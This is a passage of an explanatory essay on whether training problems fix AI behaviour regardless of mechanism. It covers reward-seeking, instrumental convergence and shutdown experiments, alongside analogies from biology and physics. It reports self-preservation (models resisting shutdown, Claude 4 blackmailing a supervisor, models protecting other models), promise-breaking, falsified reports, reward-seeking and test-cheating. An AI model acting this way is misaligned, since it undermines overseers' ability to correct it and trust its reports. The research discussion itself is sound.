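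Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, developed the idea in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 3*, they explain that they expect sufficiently impressive AIs to behave as though they want things, whether or not the AIs have anything like human feelings. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they compare this to calling something an engine because of what it does. Rocket engines, electric motors and hamster muscles have very little in common inside, so engines are multiply realizable, as mousetraps are.

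*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, also part of the online supplement, applies the idea to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Kasparov had thought a machine would lack the intuition to see the long-term value of certain moves. Deep Blue did lack it, and had no passion for chess either, but it found strong moves by searching enormous numbers of positions. A human player who lost the desire to win would play badly. The supplement compares expecting the same of Deep Blue to expecting a robotic arm to fail because it has no blood.

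This is a good answer to an objection that the computer scientist Lance Fortnow raised in Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025). Fortnow argued that a computer only follows instructions, and that treating it as an agent "substitutes metaphor for mechanism". But Deep Blue only followed instructions too, and anyone who expected it to play for a win predicted its behaviour well. Fortnow's claim that goal-directed behaviour comes from an AI's training is a stronger objection, because the behaviour may then extend only as far as the training did.

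One of Soares's readers pointed out that a chess program does nothing to stop an opponent from tipping over the board. If the program still counts as wanting to win, then what an AI wants in this behaviourist sense is little help in predicting what it will do outside its task. If it doesn't count, then a system can plan well without wanting anything.

Soares described his own point as almost a tautology, so it holds for any mechanism but predicts little. Any system that reliably completes long tasks must get round obstacles, because the problem requires it. But that doesn't mean the system will treat its owner's attempt to shut it down as an obstacle.

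To reach that conclusion, Soares adds that an AI needn't want what it was trained to pursue. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but it gave them desires for food, sex and friendship, and they later invented birth control. This second claim depends on the mechanism because it is about what a learning process produces. Yudkowsky and Soares say that predicting an AI's behaviour requires looking at how people made it. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* challenges their book on this ground, addressing the worry that current methods will produce AIs with motives too alien to be safe.

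### Wanting what one is told to want

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, objected that Soares was using "want" in two senses. Someone can ask a language model how to get X despite various obstacles, and it will suggest a way. It will often succeed if it is connected to the right tools. By Soares's definition it wants X, but if the person asks for Y instead, it wants Y. Arguments about AI risk depend on AIs having wants that people can't choose or test for, and skill at long tasks doesn't show that an AI has any.

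A commenter who largely shared Soares's view replied that an AI which wants what its prompt tells it to want still wants something. Whether people can see and control its wants is a separate question, and if they can, the outlook is fairly good. The commenter worried that further training might teach AIs to hide their reasoning. Christiano answered that Soares's argument was unnecessary on this reading, because language models were already pursuing goals when told to.

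Soares had argued elsewhere that nobody can get a complete plan from an AI and check it in advance. A chess program can't list all its moves before the game, because they depend on the opponent's. Similarly, a useful AI has to keep making decisions as events unfold, so people have to make that whole process safe. Critics replied that people could repeatedly ask a model for the next good action. For example, a company might train a model by having a person rate each hour of its work on a six-month project. The model might learn to care only about the next rating and not about the project.

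Another commenter suggested drawing a box around the system. If the box holds only the model, nothing in it might want a long-term outcome, but if it also holds the software that repeatedly prompts the model for the next step, the combined system might pursue one persistently. Both descriptions can be correct, but the larger box matters more to someone who is an obstacle to that outcome.

Christiano's objection removes the worry about hidden goals in systems that really do follow their prompts, but Russell's robot also wanted exactly what it was told to want, and it could still have a reason to resist correction. Whether it does depends on the kind of AI it is, which the task of delivering coffee doesn't determine. A robot that plans a single step and then waits for instructions would treat "stop" as its next instruction, while one that plans the whole delivery and cares only about the coffee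 would treat it as an obstacle.

Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, wants to make accepting correction the AI's only goal. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms largely agreed that disaster is the default outcome, but suggested that an AI's other goals give it a reason to resist shutdown. An AI that wanted only to be correctable would have no such reason. At the time, essentially no benchmarks, training runs or papers had tested the idea.

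## Trained models: do they do what their training problem predicts?

Harms's plan calls for an AI that cares only about accepting correction, but developers can't write a goal directly into a neural network. They reward some outputs more than others and then find out what kind of model results. Since reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to collect more reward, the obvious computational-level prediction is that it produces reward-seeking agents.

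If training has worked, a model will tend to do what earned reward in training, but this is little more than what it means for training to work. The more worrying prediction is that the model will aim at the reward itself and choose it over the task whenever it can't have both. Alex Turner disputed this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

### What reward strengthens

Turner's example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. Most of those were about the friends, the nearby shop or when to take a bite. If the person wasn't thinking about their reward circuitry, eating the pizza doesn't make them care about it.

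A robot that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin is in a similar position. Training strengthens whatever made it recognise rubbish and pick it up. If it later finds a button that delivers the reward directly, it has not learned from training to act for the sake of reward. It may even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to seek out the button, and less rubbish would reach the bin. Turner uses instrumental convergence here to argue against a feared outcome.

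Turner argues that training selects for collecting reward, but selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects equally. Like Soares, Turner points out that evolution selected humans for having descendants without making that their overriding aim.

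Theorems prove that certain learning algorithms end up with the policy that collects the most reward. Turner argues that these theorems don't apply to real agents because they require far more exploration than is realistic, since an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

Turner's essay originally described reward as strengthening the computations that came before it, but in November 2022 he withdrew this as a general claim. In the revised version, he says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. He also acknowledged that he hadn't analysed what happens when reward training starts from a language model, as it now usually does.

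### When selection favours thinking about the grader

Biologists use the Price equation to track how common a trait becomes under selection, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reward training. In the simplest case, where each output becomes more common in proportion to its reward,

change in the trait's share = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward

Cov, the covariance, is positive if outputs with the trait receive more reward on average than outputs without it. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs involve thinking about the grader, the automated process that scores them. If the average reward is 0.9 for those outputs and 0.6 for the rest, one round of training raises their share to about 14%. If the average reward is the same for both kinds, the share stays at 10%, as Turner's argument implies. If no output involves thinking about the grader, the share stays at zero,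 however much reward such an output would receive.

Turner's rubbish robot probably makes no reference to reward when its training starts. But a language model is trained on text about graders, tests and reward before its reward training begins, so some of its outputs may mention them from the start.

One reason thinking about the grader might earn more reward than just doing the task is that it works in many different environments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for measuring the pressures that make traits spread, and tests it on several models and kinds of training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

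A simple calculation shows why a variety of training environments could matter. Suppose a model has a specific habit for each environment, and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards, which starts out one-thousandth as strong as each specific one. Each round of training multiplies the strength of every habit that applies by 1.01. After 1,000 rounds in a single environment, both habits have grown by the same factor, so the general one is still one-thousandth as strong. If the rounds are split evenly over ten environments, each specific habit grows for only 100 rounds while the general one grows for all 1,000 and ends up nearly eight times as strong as any of them.

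*Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a more careful toy model, in which extra variety can make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. Turner had already written in 2022 that a broad curriculum might reinforce thinking about reward, but that it would select just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. Trying to do what the user asked is also a habit that works in many environments, so we can't predict from variety alone which general habit will win. The calculation also assumes that a habit strengthened in one environment carries over to the others, which depends on the network.

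### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a program that steered a boat in circles to collect points, hacking its reward without having any concept of reward. Conversely, a model might decide against cheating on a coding test only because the grader would probably notice. That model is seeking reward while behaving as intended.

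In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) present a way to detect models that act on what they believe the grader rewards. Changing that belief should change such a model's behaviour. They did not state the grader's preference in the prompt, because models often treat such statements as a test. In one of their examples, a model sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward doing so.

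They instead trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred another, while in the other copy's documents these preferences were swapped. The styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and the documents never showed a model following either preference. The difference in behaviour between the two copies measures how far the model follows the grader's preference over the users'.

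The documents had to give two parties opposing preferences because an earlier version, which gave only one party's preference, had failed. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favored a certain style, inferred that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3. For each stage they trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three features of code, six pairings of authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) and two directions. On average across 14 coding tests, models from later stages sided more with the grader against each of the other three authorities. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. The balance between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, so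 the models hadn't just become more responsive to authority in general.

They also tested a more important choice, whether to keep a promise. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then complete its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise after training on each set of documents.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
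|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late model's rate was already close to 87% before it had read any of the documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, about falsifying reports, also showed a small gap early and a large one late.

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose leanings they already knew. The method usually identified whom a model had learned to please, although a user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They also tested two models whose training by Redwood Research had led them to cheat on coding tasks. On one feature of code, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 points for a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5 the figures were 15 and 2.

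All the evidence of growth during training comes from one run, mostly on short coding tasks. None of the four stages had been through safety training, so they may behave differently from the o3 that the public used. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result on a new model could just mean that the model hadn't absorbed the documents.

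*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a replication published soon after, did not find the effect in Olmo 3. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reward training on automatically checked answers. Either reward-seeking depends on the details of a training run, or the documents worked less well on Olmo.

Evidence from inside models suggests that some use a representation of the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently according to how easy they are to exploit. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

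The late o3 kept or broke its promise depending on what the grader rewarded, which is hard to reconcile with Turner's expectation that agents would care about reward only weakly. The results don't refute his claim that reward won't be an agent's *main* aim. He defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. The late o3 came close to this in one half of the promise test. When it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, although that meant giving up the task. But the grader may not have been its only reason, because Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents made honesty more salient. They also don't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pursues it to protect some other aim.

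### Asking models to shut down

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, put language models in much the same position as the coffee robot. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, and partway through, each was told that requesting the next problem would shut it down (Thorstad 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*). Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to go on answering problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

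When the user's message included an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. An explicit instruction that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task lowered Grok 4's resistance to 67%. Its resistance fell to 2% only with an instruction that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction".

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) reports a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions:

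| Version | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to comply with any shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| Also told that it would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The 7% looks worse than it is, because any action other than complying at once counted as a failure, including trying to save work or submit answers early. Palisade counted only successful resistance. In the runs where Gemini was warned and still didn't comply at once, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or keeping its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

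With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. In a small replication published by BlueDot, o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with an ordinary instruction to allow it, and in none of 100 runs with instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's. No failures in 100 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and none in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

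Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, but allowed that a mild preference for survival might exist. Its researchers also tried Palisade's clarified instructions and confirmed that these worked less well than their own. So a user who writes a slightly worse instruction could still end up with a model that won't stop.

### Survival, unfinished work or imitation

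A model with a drive to survive should resist shutdown whether or not it has finished its work. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all complied with shutdown once they had finished their work, which is strong evidence against such a drive in this setting.

The results fit instrumental reasoning much better. As LeCun said of the coffee robot, a model that has finished its task has no more reason to stay on. An instruction that puts shutdown first works like a large penalty for disabling the switch. But a model that simply tries to carry out its instructions would behave the same way. If the user tells it to "finish the problems" and it also gets a message from another source that "the machine will now shut down", it has to choose without being told which matters more.

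People discussing Google DeepMind's results disagreed about whether these explanations differ. One commenter thought the models had recognised that staying switched on was useful but gave priority to explicit instructions. On that view, developers could remove each bad behaviour with another instruction, though they couldn't list every useful but unwanted action in advance. One of the investigators replied that the models had shown only narrow instrumental reasoning, about one task in one situation, and no general tendency to preserve themselves. The commenter answered that the general argument had never needed more than this narrow reasoning.

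Russell's robot does reason in just this narrow way, as the commenter says, and the investigator is right that the experiment gives little reason to expect resistance when no task is at stake. But the experiment used only a few maths problems, so it can't settle the remaining dispute about what models will do on long tasks when nobody has mentioned shutdown.

Thorstad also cautions that Palisade studied a single task in which nobody could get hurt, and that most of the resistance that remained after models were plainly told to allow shutdown came from Grok 4. He therefore sees little support for the claim that future systems will resist shutdown when their actions would cause a catastrophe. He does mention a more alarming experiment, in which Claude 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor who was planning to shut it down. The models in these experiments date from 2025, and much stronger ones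 exist now.

Imitation is another possible cause, since models are trained on text full of people and fictional machines fighting to stay alive. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown, and did so more often when they had information about other models in the scenario. The researchers suggested that models may be reproducing a human pattern of protecting others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. The coffee robot would have reason to save another robot only if that helped with the coffee, so imitation looks more plausible here than in Palisade's experiment.

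Gemini complied in Google DeepMind's "wiped and replaced" version, even though the scenario resembles the plot of many stories. This is only weak evidence against imitation, because Gemini also had very clear instructions to comply. A better test would be to threaten the model with replacement after it has finished its task, with no instruction about priorities. Resistance there would point to imitation or a survival drive, because the model would have no work left to protect.

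If training rewards a model only for finished tasks, we can predict that it will get better at finishing them. How it will respond to a request to stop halfway is much less certain, unless training included such requests. A model that finishes tasks because users ask it to could get the same scores as one that finishes them because graders reward it. Training could therefore produce either one, depending on what the model had already learned, which habits it happened to try, and how those habits carried over between environments.

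## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Reward training doesn't determine whether a model finishes tasks for its users or for its grader. Fisher's argument, by contrast, predicts the sex ratio of most species without reference to what parents want. The table compares these two cases with eight others.

| Case | Outcome | What fixes it | What stays open | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
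| Edges in images | Visual systems respond to sharp changes in brightness | Brightness usually changes sharply where objects end | The filter and the circuit | Objects that match their background |
| Sex ratio | Parents as a group invest equally in sons and daughters | Everyone has one father and one mother | Each family's ratio | Brothers competing for mates; genes that pass through one sex only |
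| Critical points | Different materials share an exponent | Dimension, symmetry and the range of the forces | The critical temperature | Measuring too far from the critical point |
| Memory and perception | Forgetting follows a power curve; people rely more on the more precise sense | How often past items recur; how precise each sense is | The brain's procedure | Free storage and search; senses that report on different objects |
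| Language models | More errors when the right answer is improbable text | Next-word prediction and the training text | The procedure the model learns | Later training that cancels the effect of the old probabilities |
| Separately trained networks | Networks agree on which items are similar | Shared tasks and data, plus a bias towards simplicity | Distances between items; the exact algorithm | A very different architecture |
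| World models | An agent's choices reveal how its world responds | Success at many long goals | Whether the agent plans with a model | Goals that concern only the next step |
| Coffee robot | The robot disables its off switch | It can't deliver coffee once it is off | What, if anything, it feels | A large enough penalty, or a robot that doesn't plan |
| Very hard tasks | The AI chooses a dangerous plan | Supposedly, most plans that work are dangerous | How the AI picks a plan | An AI that rejects dangerous plans |
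| Reward training | The model does what earned reward | Training strengthens whatever scored well | Whether the model aims at the task or the reward | Situations unlike those in training |

A prediction about AI can be strong. The result about world models is a theorem, while the one about human forgetting depends on the assumption that memory is close to optimal.

### Five conditions

A problem can fix an outcome, whatever the mechanism, if five conditions hold:

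1. We have identified the problem correctly.
2. Some process brings the system to a solution from many starting points.
3. All good solutions share the outcome, so it isn't a quirk of one of them.
4. Our description of the outcome is coarse enough.
5. No limit of the mechanism gets in the way.

They fit magnets a little loosely, since a magnet has no problem to solve, but it does have to settle into equilibrium.

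Ernst and Banks knew what problem their observers faced because they had measured the precision of each sense beforehand. Fisher's description of the parents' problem, by contrast, is sometimes incomplete. If daughters stay near home and eat the local food while sons move away, each extra daughter leaves less food for her sisters. *Widespread sex ratio polymorphism in Caenorhabditis nematodes* describes theories that predict fewer offspring of the sex that uses up local resources, and more of a sex that helps its parents raise young. A biologist who overlooked these effects would wrongly predict an even ratio, even if the algebra was correct.

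Selection corrects a skewed sex ratio, but slowly. In *An experimental demonstration of Fisher's principle*, Carvalho, Sampaio and colleagues (1998) used a naturally occurring distortion of the sex chromosomes to create fruit fly populations with only 16% males. Genes on other chromosomes that favoured sons then spread, and after 49 generations 32% of the flies were male. They calculated that reaching 49% would take 330 generations, or 29 years, and warned that such a delay could matter for endangered reptiles whose sex depends on temperature. Fisher's argument predicts the ratio a population will reach but not how soon. Reward training doesn't seem to have as dependable an end point. The late version of o3 followed its grader's preferences, but vigji found no such effect in Olmo 3.

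The theorem about world models shows that every agent that succeeds at enough goals has a world model, so all good solutions share that outcome. Højmark and colleagues cite a case where good solutions could differ. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game, and it learned to run to the right instead. Either habit would have earned the reward in training, so the reward couldn't determine which one the agent learned. The same problem arises even when a grader always rewards what the developers intended, and more training examples of the same kind won't solve it.

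Whether cases share an outcome also depends on how we describe it. Xenon and neon share a critical exponent but not a critical temperature. The representations of vision and language models match on which photos are neighbours, but much less on how far apart the photos are. A description can also be too coarse to be useful. As Thorstad objected, Turner and colleagues define power so broadly that we could correctly predict that an agent will gain it without knowing whether the agent will harm anyone.

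People combine sight and touch almost as well as possible, so their brains' limits don't interfere much with that task. But nobody can consider all the ways to group twenty insects, and when people sort things into categories, their choices depart from the ideal in ways that reflect this limit.

### When further detail makes no difference

The successful predictions share what Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, calls conditional irrelevance. For example, a pigeon might peck only at red targets. Changing a target from scarlet to green stops the pecking, so the exact shade can make a difference. But if the target is red, it doesn't matter whether it is scarlet or crimson.

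In general, let X be the higher-level facts, Y the details and E the outcome. The details are irrelevant to E, given X, if

- changing X can change E,
- changing Y can change E, and
- once X is fixed, no change to Y that is consistent with X changes E.

Woodward stresses that this is much stronger than multiple realizability. Suppose coffee machines come in many designs, some of which resist being switched off. Making coffee is multiply realizable, but knowing that a machine makes coffee isn't enough to predict whether it will resist. We could predict that only if the design made no difference to resistance across all, or nearly all, machines that make coffee.

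Often we can show only that nearly all mechanisms give the same outcome. Given the large-scale state of a gas, such as its temperature and volume, the positions and speeds of its molecules almost never affect its pressure, though a few very unusual arrangements would. Woodward considers this good enough for most explanations. He quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who said that without this sort of insensitivity to detail, anyone modelling a bulldozer would have to model its quarks.

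A detail can be irrelevant to one outcome but matter for another. In *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism* (2023), a set of comments on a book by Batterman, Woodward gives the example of the classical theory of thin gases, which explains much of their behaviour without quantum mechanics but fails for specific heat, the energy needed to warm a substance by one degree. The equations for flowing liquids require one fact about the molecules' effects, the liquid's viscosity, and leave out most other molecular detail. *Autonomy generalised* calls this kind of independence partial, because some lower-level details still matter. Resource-rational analysis is similar, since it requires knowing how much time and effort thinking takes but not which neurons do it.

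The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit had earlier proposed a related idea, program explanation. If boiling water cracks a sealed flask, some particular molecules broke the glass, but the water's temperature more or less ensured that some molecules would. In *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, Pettit says that a property programs for an effect if whatever realizes the property produces the effect, and any other possible realizer would have done so too.

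In a program explanation, the effect may still occur without the property. A target's being scarlet programs for pecking because every scarlet target gets pecked, but crimson targets get pecked too. For a property to make a difference in Pettit's sense, its absence must also program for the absence of the effect. Similarly, even if a survival instinct in an AI system reliably produces self-preservation, it doesn't follow that a system without the instinct won't preserve itself. LeCun and Zador needed that further claim, and Russell's robot is a counterexample to it.

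### How anyone knows that a detail is irrelevant

Woodward defines irrelevance, but his definition provides no method for finding it. He notes that the renormalization group provides one for some problems in physics, and leaves open whether other fields could have something similar. For critical points, physicists *derived* which details stop mattering, although parts of the derivation still have not been proved.

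For the sex ratio, biologists have tested the claim that the problem fixes the outcome. Fruit flies moved towards an even ratio under selection, and wasp mothers changed the sex ratio of their offspring with the number of rivals. Researchers have begun testing the claim in neural networks by varying the architecture while keeping the task the same, and the architecture made a difference.

In arguments about AI risk, people often assume that the problem fixes the outcome, whatever the mechanism. In his claim about dangerous plans, Bensinger treats the way an AI selects plans as a detail that won't change the outcome. Turner replies in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* that the selection method can change it. Russell's example is more careful because he states that his robot finds the best policy, but applying it to real systems still means assuming that they will resemble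 the robot.

The attempt to measure which traits spread may be the nearest thing to a renormalization group for training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tracks traits that the reward doesn't target, both in what a model writes and in its internal activity. Apollo Research's framework has a similar aim. These researchers want to know which differences grow and which shrink, as physicists do when they study a critical point. But while a critical point's growth factors are the same for every material in its class, a trait's growth depends on the rewards and on the network, so researchers may have to measure it again for each training run.

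### Does a missing mechanism matter?

These ideas suggest a way to test whether it matters that an AI lacks a mechanism that produces some outcome in humans or animals. We can work out which of the five conditions that mechanism met, then check whether anything in the AI meets it. If nothing in the AI meets that condition, the missing mechanism matters.

Studying only one kind of animal can mislead us about which features matter to a pattern that many kinds share. Rice (2022), in *Modeling Multiscale Patterns*, discusses a simple model of flocks in which each particle keeps moving and repeatedly adopts the average direction of its neighbours, with some random error. If the particles are crowded and the errors are small, they all end up moving the same way. Birds, fish and bacteria show similar patterns. A starling with a broken wing can't keep up with its flock, but fish move together without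 wings. Rice argues that a feature can make a difference within one system and none to the wider pattern. However, the particles do have to respond to their neighbours to form a flock.

AI systems have no evolved instincts, and LeCun and Zador took this as a reason not to expect self-preservation. A mouse needs an instinctive fear of cats because it can't reason that it will have no more young if a cat eats it. An AI that understands its off switch and plans ahead can work out that it won't finish its task if it is switched off. While it is trying to complete a task, its lack of instincts therefore gives little assurance that it won't try to prevent a shutdown.

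The survival instinct matters more once a task is finished. Animals keep avoiding danger even when they have nothing left to achieve, while the models that Google DeepMind tested accepted shutdown after finishing their tasks. Lacking the instinct also matters in a system that can't plan. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) likewise treats instrumental convergence as conditional, with capability and goal-directedness making self-preservation useful only under some conditions.

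Another disanalogy is that developers train AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges a network's weights in the direction that most improves its score, whereas animals evolved by reproducing. In evolution, reproduction is part of the process that brings a population to a solution, and reward training can do a similar job. Biologists describe selection with the replicator equation:

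change in a type's share ∝ share × (its payoff − average payoff)

Now imagine a learner that presses button A with probability p and button B otherwise. If A pays u, the learner raises p by s × u × (1 − p), where s is a small step size. If B pays v, it lowers p by s × v × p. On average, p changes by

p × su(1 − p) − (1 − p) × svp = s × p(1 − p)(u − v)

The replicator equation gives exactly this for two types with payoffs u and v. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites a 1997 theorem by Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin that connects reinforcement learning to the replicator equation more generally. If an argument assumes only that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more common, it applies to the AI even though nobody bred it.

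Rare behaviour can still spread differently under gradient descent than under selection. In the simplest version, the learner keeps an adjustable score for each button and turns the scores into probabilities. The average change in p is proportional to p²(1 − p)²(u − v). Behaviour that starts at 0.1% instead of 1% spreads about ten times more slowly under the replicator equation, but about a hundred times more slowly under gradient descent. Rare behaviour that selection would eventually favour might therefore not become common before training ends.

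Some evolutionary results also depend on having a population. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) describes natural selection and reinforcement learning with similar equations, but the equations for selection track strategies in a population, while those for reinforcement learning track one learner's actions. In Fisher's argument, sons become valuable because other parents have produced too few of them. A model trained alone on maths problems earns the same reward for a correct answer however common correct answers are, so training doesn't push it towards an even mix of right and wrong answers.

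People who point out that nobody bred AI often mean that developers choose what to reward. That is a difference in the problem, and it can matter a great deal. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios led to improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training. This undermines the argument that AI must share the ambitions of evolved animals because a similar process shaped it, though it doesn't show that developers can always get the behaviour they want.

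Language models also learn from human text, unlike the coffee robot or Bensinger's random draw of plans. The text largely determines where reward training starts, which matters a lot for some outcomes but little for those that training reaches from almost any starting point. The theorem about world models applies whether an agent learned from books or by trial and error, but o1's errors on ciphers still reflected how probable the answers were as text.

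This difference can make a model more or less safe. Human writing contains both moral reasons for refusing a harmful plan and stories about machines that resist being shut down, and reward training can strengthen whichever of the resulting habits scores well. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* analyses "rich-get-richer" effects of this kind, in which a model's earlier training influences how reward training changes it.

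If variety can make up for a low starting probability, as in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the influence of human text might fade as reward training becomes longer and more varied. Developers could test this by giving the same reward training to models first trained on different text and checking whether their behaviour becomes more alike.
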